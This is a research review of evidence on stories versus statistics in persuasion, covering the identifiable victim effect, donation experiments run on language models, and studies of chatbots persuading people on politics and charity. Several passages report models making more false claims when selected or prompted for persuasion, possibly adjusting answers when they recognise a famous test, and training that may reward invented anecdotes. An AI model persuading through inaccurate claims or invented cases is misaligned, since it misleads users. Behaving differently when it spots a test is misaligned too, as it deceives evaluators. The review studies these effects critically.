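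The effect of a statistic fades so much faster that a story's effect can start out smaller and be larger by the next day. If a statistic moves someone's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 10, then at those rates the statistic's effect would be about 5 points after a day and the story's about 7.

A meta-analysis of 14 studies with delayed follow-ups partly supports this. Narratives affected attitudes and intentions more than other messages did, both immediately and at follow-up, and affected behaviour more at follow-up. The two kinds of message did not differ in their effect on beliefs. The comparison messages were non-narrative texts of any kind, which may be easier to remember than a bare count of reviews.

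People forget stories more slowly than statistics, which makes an invented case more harmful to the user, who may remember Claire long after forgetting that 35 people in 100 noticed little change. This difference in memory can't explain why a rater would prefer the answer about Claire, because raters choose while both answers are still on the screen.

### A story that tried not to persuade

Freeman and colleagues wanted to know whether a story could hold readers' attention without swaying them. They invented a disease and a drug to treat it, and wrote up the same trial results in two ways. One was a list of bullet points in the style of a European regulator. The other was a journalist's account of looking into the drug for a friend with the disease. It avoided strongly emotional language and gave benefits and risks about equal space. Each of 1,309 people in Britain read one version and rated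 on a slider whether they would license the drug, from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 100 (strongly approve).

Support averaged 63.1 among those who read the bullet points and 58.4 among those who read the story (*d* = 0.18). Readers of the story found it slightly more engaging (*d* = 0.12) and remembered slightly more, with 5.8 correct answers out of 10 compared with 5.6 for readers of the bullet points. They didn't see the story as a stronger attempt to persuade them.

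Neither text argued for licensing the drug, so this result doesn't show that stories persuade less. The story's readers rated the drug's benefits the same as other readers did but its risks higher, so the format, or something that came with it, made them more cautious. Freeman and colleagues suspect their own wording was the cause. The bullet points mentioned "a significant difference in the risk of blindness", and some readers may not have understood that the drug could blind people, whereas the story listed blindness among the serious side effects.

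One of their results doesn't fit that explanation well. In the memory test, 34.4% of the story's readers wrongly answered that the trials had recorded no blindness, compared with 27.5% of those who read the bullet points. If the bullet points had obscured the risk, the error should have been more common among those who read them. Freeman and colleagues also consider that the story may have made the risk feel more real. Its readers did rate the language as more emotional, despite the efforts to keep it neutral. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, careful writers who were trying to be balanced shifted people's decisions by almost five points, and the readers didn't notice any extra pressure.

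### Warm storytellers and competent statisticians

A message also affects what people think of its sender. Clark, Green and Simons (2019), in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, tested this in five experiments. In three of them, John asks his colleague Dave whether to open an account at a bank. Dave either reports that 80% of its customers are satisfied or describes how the bank saved a friend thousands of dollars on a home loan. Readers then rated Dave's warmth and competence from 1 to 5.

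Dave seemed more competent with the statistic, by 0.11 to 0.27 points, and warmer with the story, by 0.03 to 0.13 points. The warmth differences are tiny, and are consistently significant only in an analysis that adjusts each rating for the other. It made no difference whether John was said to want "the facts" or "the customer experience".

The gaps were much wider in the last experiment, in which 203 students read two passages about teaching methods side by side, one with a story and one with statistics. They rated the storyteller 1.03 points warmer and the other writer 1.09 points more competent. The topic and the passages had also changed, so the side-by-side format may not explain the whole increase, but it is a plausible cause because a contrast is easier to see when both texts are in view. Preference raters nearly always compare texts this way.

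The students also had to pick one of the writers as a partner. For a friendly chat with another pair, 52.9% chose the storyteller, but only 34.6% did for a competition. In both tasks, students were more likely to pick a writer they saw as warmer or more competent. If raters form similar impressions of a chatbot, an anecdote would make its answer seem warmer but less competent, and whether that helped would depend on what the rater thinks the user wants. But Clark and colleagues tested only human speakers, and none who used a story and a statistic together.

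### Being persuaded and preferring the answer

Almost everything so far concerns what readers came to believe or intend. Raters instead judge which text is better, and the text that persuades them more may not be the one they rate higher.

Hoeken asked readers whether they accepted the mayor's claim, and then how strong they found the argument. The anecdote about Groningen and the list of reasons were equally persuasive, but readers rated the reasons almost a point stronger, at 3.91 against 3.00. Acceptance and perceived strength correlated at 0.66 for the anecdote and 0.58 for the statistics, but at only 0.38 for the reasons. Hoeken interprets this to mean that readers noticed how sound the reasons were only when he asked them to rate the argument's strength.

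In the experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, vivid messages earned higher ratings without changing attitudes any more than plain ones. Hoeken's result suggests the reverse could also happen. People who stop to assess an argument mark down a weak anecdote, so raters could give Dennis's story a low score even if it persuades people.

Clark and colleagues had people rate story and statistical versions of arguments on four topics, only to check that the passages were equally good. The seven-point scale combined how persuasive the argument was, how good the advice was and how likely someone would be to follow it. On banking, education and active learning, the statistical version scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On weight loss, the story scored 0.74 points higher (*d* = 0.57). The passages differed in content as well as in form,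 so the weight-loss story may just have contained better advice. The results across the four topics don't show a general preference for stories.

Whether raters favor stories could depend a great deal on how much thought they give to the choice. Nvidia's raters have to justify their preference, which puts them in much the same position as Hoeken's readers when he asked them to judge the argument. A user who taps a thumbs-up button may not consider whether Dennis's story is good evidence about laptops.

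## Whether one named victim moves people and models more than a number

Most experiments on stories and statistics ask readers for an opinion, whereas charities ask for money, often with a single child on the poster. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the death of a particular person stirs anxiety, guilt and awe, but that "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to give more help to one identified person than to people described by a statistic. Their usual example is Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a well in Texas in the 1980s. The public sent over $700,000 for her rescue, money that could have saved hundreds of other children if spent on preventive health care.

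An answer about Claire and her migraines replaces a statistic with one identified person, so a strong identifiable victim effect would support the premise that such cases move readers more than plain facts do. Language models can also take the same tests as people, and one researcher has compared a model's results before and after the training that uses raters' judgements.

### A victim without a description

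A named child differs from a statistic in several ways. She has a face and a story, her misfortune is certain, and she is the entire group that needs help. If donors give more to her, any of these differences could be the reason. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed these differences and varied only whether the victim had already been chosen.

In their laboratory experiment, 76 students each received $10 in tokens and drew cards, and half of them lost the money. Those who kept theirs could share it with one of the losers, known only by a number. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. The first group gave $3.42 on average and the second gave $2.12 (Cohen's *d* of about 0.59). Similar shares of the two groups gave nothing (15% and 19%), so drawing the number first led to larger gifts but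 hardly any more givers.

In the field experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh who had just earned $5 for filling out a survey received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four families on the waiting list and said either that the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house or that it would choose later. Readers gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it hadn't (*d* of about 0.26).

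Both groups of readers had the same descriptions, so vivid writing can't explain these gaps. Part of an anecdote's effect may therefore come from simply believing that a particular person exists. Claire gives that impression in a way that "imagine someone who has eight attacks a month" does not. The evidence is thin, because the field result only just reached statistical significance. Small and Loewenstein suspected that emotion was responsible, but when they gave the two letters to another 42 students, both groups reported about the same sympathy for the family.

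### Rokia and the lesson about Baby Jessica

The best-known test of the effect also gives the victim a face and a story. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on and around a university campus $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children and an envelope for donations. One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other listed figures on hunger in Africa, such as three million children short of food in Malawi. People could give any whole number of dollars up to five.

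The researchers wanted to know whether people would treat the two causes more equally if they thought harder about the choice. The table gives the average donations in the three studies that tested this.

| Study | What donors did or read first | To Rokia | To the statistical victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (121 people) | Nothing | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | A short lesson on the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
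| 3 (159 people) | Nothing | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 3 | The hunger figures, next to Rokia's story | $1.43 | – |
| 4 (165 people) | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| 4 | Arithmetic problems | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson in Study 1 explained that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as the example. It halved gifts to Rokia and barely raised gifts to the statistical victims, which almost closed the gap between the two but lowered the total given.

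Small and colleagues worried that the wording of the lesson had influenced people, because saying that people give more to individuals might sound like a complaint that they give too much. In Study 2, 99 people read either that version or one saying that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and average donations in all four groups were between $1.00 and $1.43.

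Study 3 most closely resembles a chatbot's answer that combines a case with figures. Donors who saw the hunger statistics alongside Rokia's story gave $0.95 less than those who saw only the story, which removed about three-quarters of her advantage. In the surgery experiment by Ubel and colleagues, testimonials still swayed people who had all read the same success rate. So figures can reduce a case's influence, but not reliably. One difference is that the hunger figures made Rokia's case look small, while the success rate didn't make any patient's experience look less important.

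In Study 4, some people worked out sums before reading the letter, and others described how words such as "baby" made them feel. Doing sums roughly halved gifts to Rokia and had no significant effect on gifts to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues conclude that calculation suppresses sympathy for an individual but doesn't create sympathy for a group. Their direct evidence about feelings is weaker. In Study 1, people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Among those who had no lesson, however, feelings correlated more strongly with gifts for Rokia's readers (0.55) than for readers of the statistics (0.39).

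If these results are right, they suggest that the pull of a single case will be weaker in careful ratings than in charity appeals.

Besides describing a child, Rokia's letter promised that her life would "be changed for the better" by the gift, while the letter with the hunger figures made no promise about what a dollar would do. A sensible donor might prefer Rokia's letter for that reason alone.

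### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, tested the effect of identifying victims separately from the effect of their number. They asked students in Israel to contribute to life-saving treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight, with or without identifying details such as a picture. In their second study, students offered an average of 53 for the single child with details and 36 without. Details seemed to have the opposite effect for the group of eight, where offers averaged 30 with details and 45 without. Kogut and Ritov concluded that the identified victim effect is largely restricted to single victims.

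However, the sums varied widely. Each average came from fewer than about 30 students, and among those who read about one child, the standard deviations were larger than the averages. A few generous students can change the pattern in data this noisy.

### What larger studies found

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, or a *d* of about 0.10. They found the effect reliable mainly under certain conditions: a single victim who bears little responsibility for the need, a photograph of a child in poverty, and a request for money. Rokia's letter met all of these conditions, but Claire's story has no photograph or request to the reader.

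*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, by Maier, Wong and Feldman, repeated the original experiments and found no detectable effect. It is the only replication that FORRT's online atlas of repeated studies lists for *Sympathy and callousness*. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.3%. That limit corresponds to a *d* of about 0.11, so the result rules out an effect close to the size of Rokia's original advantage but is compatible with the small average effect that Lee and Feeley reported.

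*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Israeli experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions. Participants imagined they had just earned $5 and decided how much to give towards an expensive new drug. On average, they gave $2.75 to a single child with a name and picture and $2.85 to one without. Groups of eight received $2.72 and $2.70 respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

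The scale may have hidden a difference, because many people chose its $5 maximum, whereas the Israeli students could name any sum. It could still show some differences, since a group of eight American children received $2.80 and a group of eight Russian children $2.22.

Another possible explanation is that people behave differently when the money is real. The donors who read about Rokia gave up dollar bills they had just earned, while the participants in both replications only imagined giving. Small and Loewenstein point out that hypothetical requests are less likely to engage people emotionally. But the Israeli study that Majumder and colleagues repeated was hypothetical too, so this can't explain why they got a different result. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by Bekkers and colleagues in which the effect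 failed both in field experiments and in a registered report, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

Publication bias is a simpler explanation for the early successes. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so an average of published studies comes out too high. Majumder and colleagues note that the three studies with the most statistical power in Lee and Feeley's collection had effects of almost zero. One of them, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the whole collection and allowed for publication bias, the average correlation fell from 0.05 to 0.002. In their analysis, the data were about 15 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one.

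However, *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, found that people help less as the group of victims gets larger. This doesn't quite answer whether naming a victim matters, since victims in a group of any size can be named or anonymous. Majumder and colleagues also list mixed findings from newer experiments. In one, contrary to the meta-analysis, three adults attracted more help than one. In another, adding a photograph increased donations.

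The identifiable victim effect therefore gives the first premise little support. In people, the effect is small or absent on average, and the strongest evidence for it comes from appeals for money that include a photograph. A typical chatbot answer contains neither a photograph nor an appeal for money. Donors also aren't judging which of two letters is better, as preference raters do with answers.

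### Sixteen models and five dollars

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran versions of these experiments on 16 language models from nine companies in March and April 2026. In the basic experiment, Raiyan told each model that it had earned $5 for a survey and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The model then received either a description of one child, Rokia or a similar child, or the figures on hunger, and chose a whole number of dollars to donate. No money changed hands. Raiyan repeated the request with different wordings and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The settings were 0, at which a model nearly always picks the most likely word, and 0.7, at which its answers vary more. The ten experiments produced 51,955 usable responses.

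Across all models, the identified child received $4.06 on average and the statistical victims $3.79 (pooled *d* = 0.223). The models differed widely, as this selection shows.

| Model | To the identified child | To the statistical victims | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
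| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Cohen's *d* divides by the spread of the answers, so it can mislead by inflating a small difference when a model gives almost the same answer every time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the statistical victims only five cents more, yet its *d* is −0.30. The spread in a single model's answers reflects little more than changes in wording and chance, not the differences between individuals found in experiments on people.

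Raiyan describes the pooled effect in models as about twice the human effect, citing Lee and Feeley for a human *d* of 0.10 with single victims. But Lee and Feeley's abstract gives the equivalent correlation, 0.05, as the average for all 41 studies, not just those with single victims. If identified groups produce almost no effect, as Raiyan also reports, the human average for single victims must be above 0.10, and the gap between models and people is smaller than Raiyan describes. If Maier and colleagues are right about publication bias, the human effect is close to zero and the gap is larger.

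The results also change with temperature. GPT-5.2 favoured the identified child at temperature 0 (*d* = 0.44) and the statistical victims at 0.7 (*d* = −1.57). GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse, from −0.39 to 2.64. Kimi K2.5's effect, the largest in the table, comes from only 35 responses and was 0.20 at temperature 0.

Even the pooled figure is uncertain. An appendix gives a *d* of 0.243 at temperature 0 and 0.096 at temperature 0.7, where Raiyan collected most of the responses. The average gifts to the identified child at those temperatures were $3.62 and $3.52, which cannot combine to give the headline average of $4.06. That average apparently comes from only some of the responses.

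The effect was much larger in an experiment on children from different countries. The identified child received at least a dollar more on average, and *d* ranged from 0.99 for a child in Mali to 1.26 for one in the United States. Differences between the texts partly explain this larger effect. The prompt invited the model to help with "the medical treatment described below". One version described Emily, who has freckles and a dog called Biscuit and is in hospital with a severe illness. The other gave poverty and illness rates for Appalachia and described no treatment, so a model that simply followed the instructions had a reason to give Emily more.

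### Where the models differ from people

If the models had simply absorbed a human habit, they should respond as people do when the conditions change, and sometimes they did. Like the donors on campus, they gave more to the identified child after answering questions about feelings ($3.35) than after doing arithmetic ($2.84).

The lesson about Baby Jessica had opposite effects on people and models. People who read it gave less to Rokia and about the same to the statistical victims. The models gave the same to the identified child and about 18 cents less to the statistical victims, which widened the gap from $0.36 to $0.54. Raiyan nevertheless presents the result as a close match to the human one. When asked, the models could correctly describe the identifiable victim effect about 94.5% of the time.

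Telling models to think step by step about the situation and the best use of the money unexpectedly raised the effect from *d* = 0.15, with no instruction to reason, to *d* = 0.41. Only an instruction to consider lives saved per dollar and total welfare removed the effect (*d* = −0.05). Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more likely, but has not yet checked this against the models' written reasoning.

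A full description also raised models' gifts to a group of eight, by more than it raised gifts to one child, and both ended up at about $3.60. But models favored Rokia when they could divide the $5 between her and a general fund for the millions affected. On average, they gave her $2.47, gave the fund $1.28 and kept the rest.

One experiment is especially relevant to invented cases because it added details one at a time. Changing "a child" to "a 7-year-old child" raised donations by 38 cents. Adding a sex, a name and a home town then lowered them, to $3.27 for "Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali". A full story with her braids, her brother and the village well raised them again, to $3.62. By this measure, the name and home town in "Claire, a 34-year-old teacher from Leeds" add nothing, and any effect on readers must come from what happens to her.

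In nine of the ten experiments, the model was also told that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model can follow that instruction by predicting what people do in such studies, and its training text probably includes many descriptions of the original results. Its answers may then show what it has learned about donors but not how it would divide money if a charity asked it to. The basic experiment also included versions without this instruction.

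### Did preference training cause the rise?

Raiyan argues that RLHF amplifies the effect because raters reward answers that seem empathetic. This would be direct evidence for the fourth premise of the argument about raters, that training passes on and amplifies a preference for individual cases. The main support comes from two Llama 3 70B models, where *d* rises from 0.47 before instruction tuning to 1.38 after.

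Most of that rise comes from the tuned model's answers varying far less than the base model's. The base model gave the identified child $0.86 more than the statistical victims, and the tuned model gave her $0.99 more, so the gap grew by only 13 cents. If the tuned model's answers had varied as much as the base model's, its *d* would have been about 0.54.

The comparison is weaker still at temperature 0.7, the only setting for which the appendix gives figures for both models. The gap in favor of the named child was 75 cents for the base model and 80 cents for the tuned one. Instruction tuning made the model more generous and more predictable, but it barely changed the gap at this temperature.

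The true gap may be larger than 99 cents, because the tuned model gave the identified child the full $5 every time and might have given her more if the limit were higher. Raising the budget to $100 would be an easy way to find out.

The other Llama pair isn't usable, which leaves only one pair to compare. The smaller tuned model, Llama 3 8B, gave $5 to everyone. Its base version often failed to answer in the required format, and the remaining answers were too few to show a reliable difference.

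Even a clear difference within that pair wouldn't show that RLHF caused it. The sample answers used in instruction tuning could be enough to teach a model to be generous to needy children, and Raiyan acknowledges that the two versions may differ in other ways. A better test would run the experiment on one model before any tuning, after training on the sample answers, and after preference training.

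Raiyan offers two further arguments. The first is that the effect is much larger in GPT-OSS-120B than in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (1.55 compared with −0.19), which Raiyan suggests is because a bigger model absorbs more of its alignment training. But both models are tuned, so the comparison tests size rather than tuning, and at temperature 0 the bigger model favours the statistical victims. The second is that step-by-step reasoning increases the effect most in models trained to be helpful. The most striking figure here is a *d* of 6.37 for the tuned Llama 3 70B, which Raiyan attributes to answers stuck at $5.

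The models that reverse the effect are the biggest problem for the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are instruction-tuned too, and their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, helped develop RLHF. Raiyan suggests that their training led them to favour the greater number. That may be true, but if training explains both the large positive effects and the negative ones, the spread across models is not evidence that preference training pushes in one direction. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 also differ in direction, though they share a base model. V3 favours the identified child, while R1, which had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning, favours the statistical victims, so what a company rewards may matter more than whether it uses human ratings.

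*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) also had language models hand out money, giving 14 models 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Every appeal comes from a named individual, so the results can't independently show whether models prefer an individual to a statistic.

It does show that the content of a personal story affects how models allocate money. The models gave more to someone who had lost a job in layoffs than to someone who had lost one because of drinking, and the stated cause of the need mattered roughly ten times as much as the claimant's race or gender. If one person's story can bring in much more money than another's, the measured effect of an identified victim depends heavily on which victim the researcher writes about. Rokia, a hungry child who did nothing to cause her situation, is close to the most favourable choice.

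Lukk also found that models behave differently when a test is obvious. When several requests in the same prompt were identical except for the names, most models split the $10,000 equally, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. When the requests also differed in their circumstances, which disguised the comparison, the gap was $121. Raiyan's prompts reuse the text of a famous experiment almost word for word, so some models may have recognised it and adjusted their answers. It is hard to guess whether that would raise or lower their gifts to Rokia.

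### Reading about Rokia and inventing Claire

All of Raiyan's experiments test how a model responds to a story someone else wrote, while the worry about raters concerns a model that writes the story itself. A model could give every dollar to Rokia and still answer questions about migraines with plain percentages, because a donation task doesn't reward or penalize its writing style. GPT-5.2 gives more to the statistical victims, but it might still open its advice with a patient like Claire if a reward model had scored such openings highly.

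A model's response to stories matters more directly when the model is used as a rater. Even then, it might be generous to a named victim like Rokia and still mark down an anecdote that doesn't answer the question.

To test the writing itself, a researcher would have to use a request that doesn't specify the form of the answer. They could ask the base and tuned versions of a model what to expect from a migraine tablet, or ask them to draft a letter for a hunger charity from a page of figures, and then count how many of the people mentioned in the answers are real.

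## Whether AI persuades by stories or by many claims

Raiyan's models read stories that someone else had written. In other studies, models did the writing and researchers measured how much people changed their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these projects, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each person discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them of one of 707 positions. The conversations averaged about seven turns and nine minutes. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

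### Asking a model for facts or for stories

For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt asked for plenty of facts and evidence, and the storytelling prompt asked for personal experiences and compelling narratives. Four others told the model to listen to the user's views before arguing, to show that other people agreed, to appeal to the user's moral values, or to argue like a British parliamentarian. The last one described all these strategies and let the model choose.

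The information prompt worked best, moving people by 10.60 points on average, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which gave no strategy. Asking for facts therefore helped by about 2.3 points, while asking for stories helped by at most 1.37, since no other prompt beat the basic one by more than that. The prompts to make moral appeals or to listen first did worse than the basic prompt.

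This study tested stories told by a chatbot. A model that follows the storytelling prompt has to borrow someone else's experience or make one up, and users who know they are talking to a machine may discount both. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the strategies as current models carry them out.

### Counting the claims

The information prompt may have worked because it led the models to make more claims in each conversation. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim in the models' messages, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any score above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also reviewed 198 of the messages. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84. GPT-4o's scores put 81% of the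 claims above 50, though the count may have left out uncheckable details like Claire's.

Across the prompts, claim density (the number of such claims in a conversation) had a correlation of 0.77 with persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. With only eight prompts, the correlation is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99). When the researchers compared every combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion. They assigned the prompts at random but not the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy conversations could account for part of the persuasion.

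The information prompt's 27% advantage doesn't hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the same prompt with a plain request to persuade, in an experiment with 12,988 people on two American policies. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 did slightly better with the information prompt. GPT-4.1 did much worse with it, raising the share of people on its side by only 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for the plain request. Averaged over the four models, the prompt made no clear difference. The study didn't test storytelling, so it isn't evidence that stories work better.

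### A reward model trained on changes of belief

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, though not on raters' choices between answers. Theirs learned from how far people's opinions had moved.

The team began with 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, and knew each person's opinion before and after. They trained another version of GPT-4o as a reward model, to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how that person's opinion would change. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. This is a gentler kind of optimisation than RLHF, because the reward only selected among replies that the language model could already write and didn't change the model itself.

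On two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, this selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The reward model's only target was the change in people's opinions, not the number or accuracy of claims. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the average gain was 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike and the reward model had fewer distinct options.

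The extra claims probably explain only about a seventh of the 2.32-point gain, since 1.15 more claims at 0.30 points each would add about 0.35 points. The reward model seems to have selected for something else as well, such as which claims people find relevant or how a reply presents them, possibly including how vivid it is. Storytelling as an overall strategy can't explain the rest, because the reward model only chose between replies written under the same prompt.

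### Why the false claims look like a by-product

Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but the two didn't always go together.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
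| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate, compared with the information prompt | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

One possible explanation is that false claims persuade better than true ones, since a writer who is free to invent can make up the ideal statistic. The other is that models persuade by making more claims and get more of them wrong as they do, so the false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than the reason it works.

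The researchers tested whether falsehoods are especially persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The model made more inaccurate claims than it did with the ordinary information prompt but was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the model fabricated only slightly more than usual when told to. But a broader analysis also found that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive.

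The March 2025 version of GPT-4o illustrates how the by-product could arise. With the other prompts, it made fewer than 10 claims per conversation, and 78% were accurate. With the information prompt, it made more than 25, and 62% were accurate. If we round these counts to 10 and 25, accurate claims rose from about 8 to 15 or 16, so only about half of the 15 extra claims were accurate. False claims rose from about two to nine or ten. The model may have used its best-supported facts first and then weaker ones.

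### Debaters, canvassers and speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models and expert humans persuade people on ten British policy questions. All the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to argue with information. They beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and 19 professional canvassers by 5.9.

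The models' advantage came largely from writing more and replying faster. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

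The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with models. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Including false claims therefore improved the prediction, which suggests that they persuaded people too. Thirteen groups is a small sample, and persuaders who make more claims also write more words. However, the number of claims remained the stronger predictor when the researchers analysed both together. They also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, as the by-product explanation would predict.

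In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher suggests that facts work for chatbots because people see machines as less fallible than humans. This may contribute, but claim density predicted persuasion just as well among the human persuaders, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or a chatbot.

The human persuaders were free to tell stories, and in 71% of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, though the category is too broad to isolate the effect of stories. The humans' influence also didn't last better than the models'. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans'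 from 7.3 to 0.4. People may forget statistics faster than stories, as Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann found, but that gave the humans no visible advantage here.

### From opinions to donations

Research on human-written messages suggests that stories do better when the outcome measured is what people intend to do, rather than their opinions. Facts may also be less effective at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight strategies for getting people to act on real British petitions. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, it found that dense information was less effective at producing political action.

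To test behaviour themselves, they therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 focus on what donations to Save the Children achieve. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Concrete facts can evidently move people to give. But donors also rated the model higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions, and the experiment had no storytelling version for comparison.

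Written appeals show a much smaller advantage for AI. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six short social media posts for cancer charities, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the average post by the model received 14.2% of the bonus and the average post by a writer trained in behavioural science received 12.7%. In the second, with 642 participants, the model's posts averaged 13.3% and those by paid members of the public averaged 10.5%.

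The model's posts used more positive emotion and more moral language than the human ones, had longer words, and were harder to read. Any of these differences, or a more polished style, could explain the extra fraction of a cent. The instructions invited emotional language but ruled out false claims, and the 280-character limit left little room for a story. The result is therefore compatible with a preference for emotional writing, but it is not evidence about the effect of invented cases.

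### What models do without being told to persuade

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how models argue in ordinary conversations, where the user hasn't asked to be persuaded. They turned 40 Reddit posts on mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge into opening questions, had a language model play the user, and collected replies from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled up to three persuasive techniques in each of 7,657 replies.

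Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. Stories weren't among the six most common techniques, so they appeared in fewer than 20% of replies. Only 22.6% of popular Reddit comments on the same posts contained a logical appeal, while testimony from ordinary people was 7.8 percentage points more common in those comments than in the models' replies. The models' techniques also varied by subject, with 53.1% of their replies in conversations about mental health offering encouragement.

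These labels are rough, since human experts had also marked only about 58% of the techniques that Gemini named in a check. They also record only which technique a reply used, not whether its story was true. Even so, all five models had already been trained to suit users. If that training had given them a strong general tendency to tell anecdotes, stories should have been easier to find. A weaker tendency, or one confined to particular subjects, could still produce many stories about people like Claire.

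### Changing a mind and winning a vote

The first premise is that vivid text and stories move readers more than plain facts do. Experiments in which chatbots argued about politics give evidence against this for stories. They don't settle the question for vividness, because they varied the models' strategies and not how easy their claims were to picture. They also suggest another way for ratings to reduce accuracy. If raters reward whatever persuades them, models could learn to make many claims, many of them false, without inventing any stories.

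But raters choose between answers and don't report how much each one changed their minds. Many of the answers are single messages, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a single 200-word message was only about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation. A political persuader also argues for one side, and a rater looking for helpful advice might rate one-sided answers lower.

How much readers like a text is only loosely related to whether it moves them to act. In the donation experiments, readers could click "like" or "dislike" on each post, much as chatbot users do with thumbs-up buttons. These reactions correlated with donations at 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. In the second, posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion raised more money than generic ones, but readers didn't rate them as significantly more persuasive.

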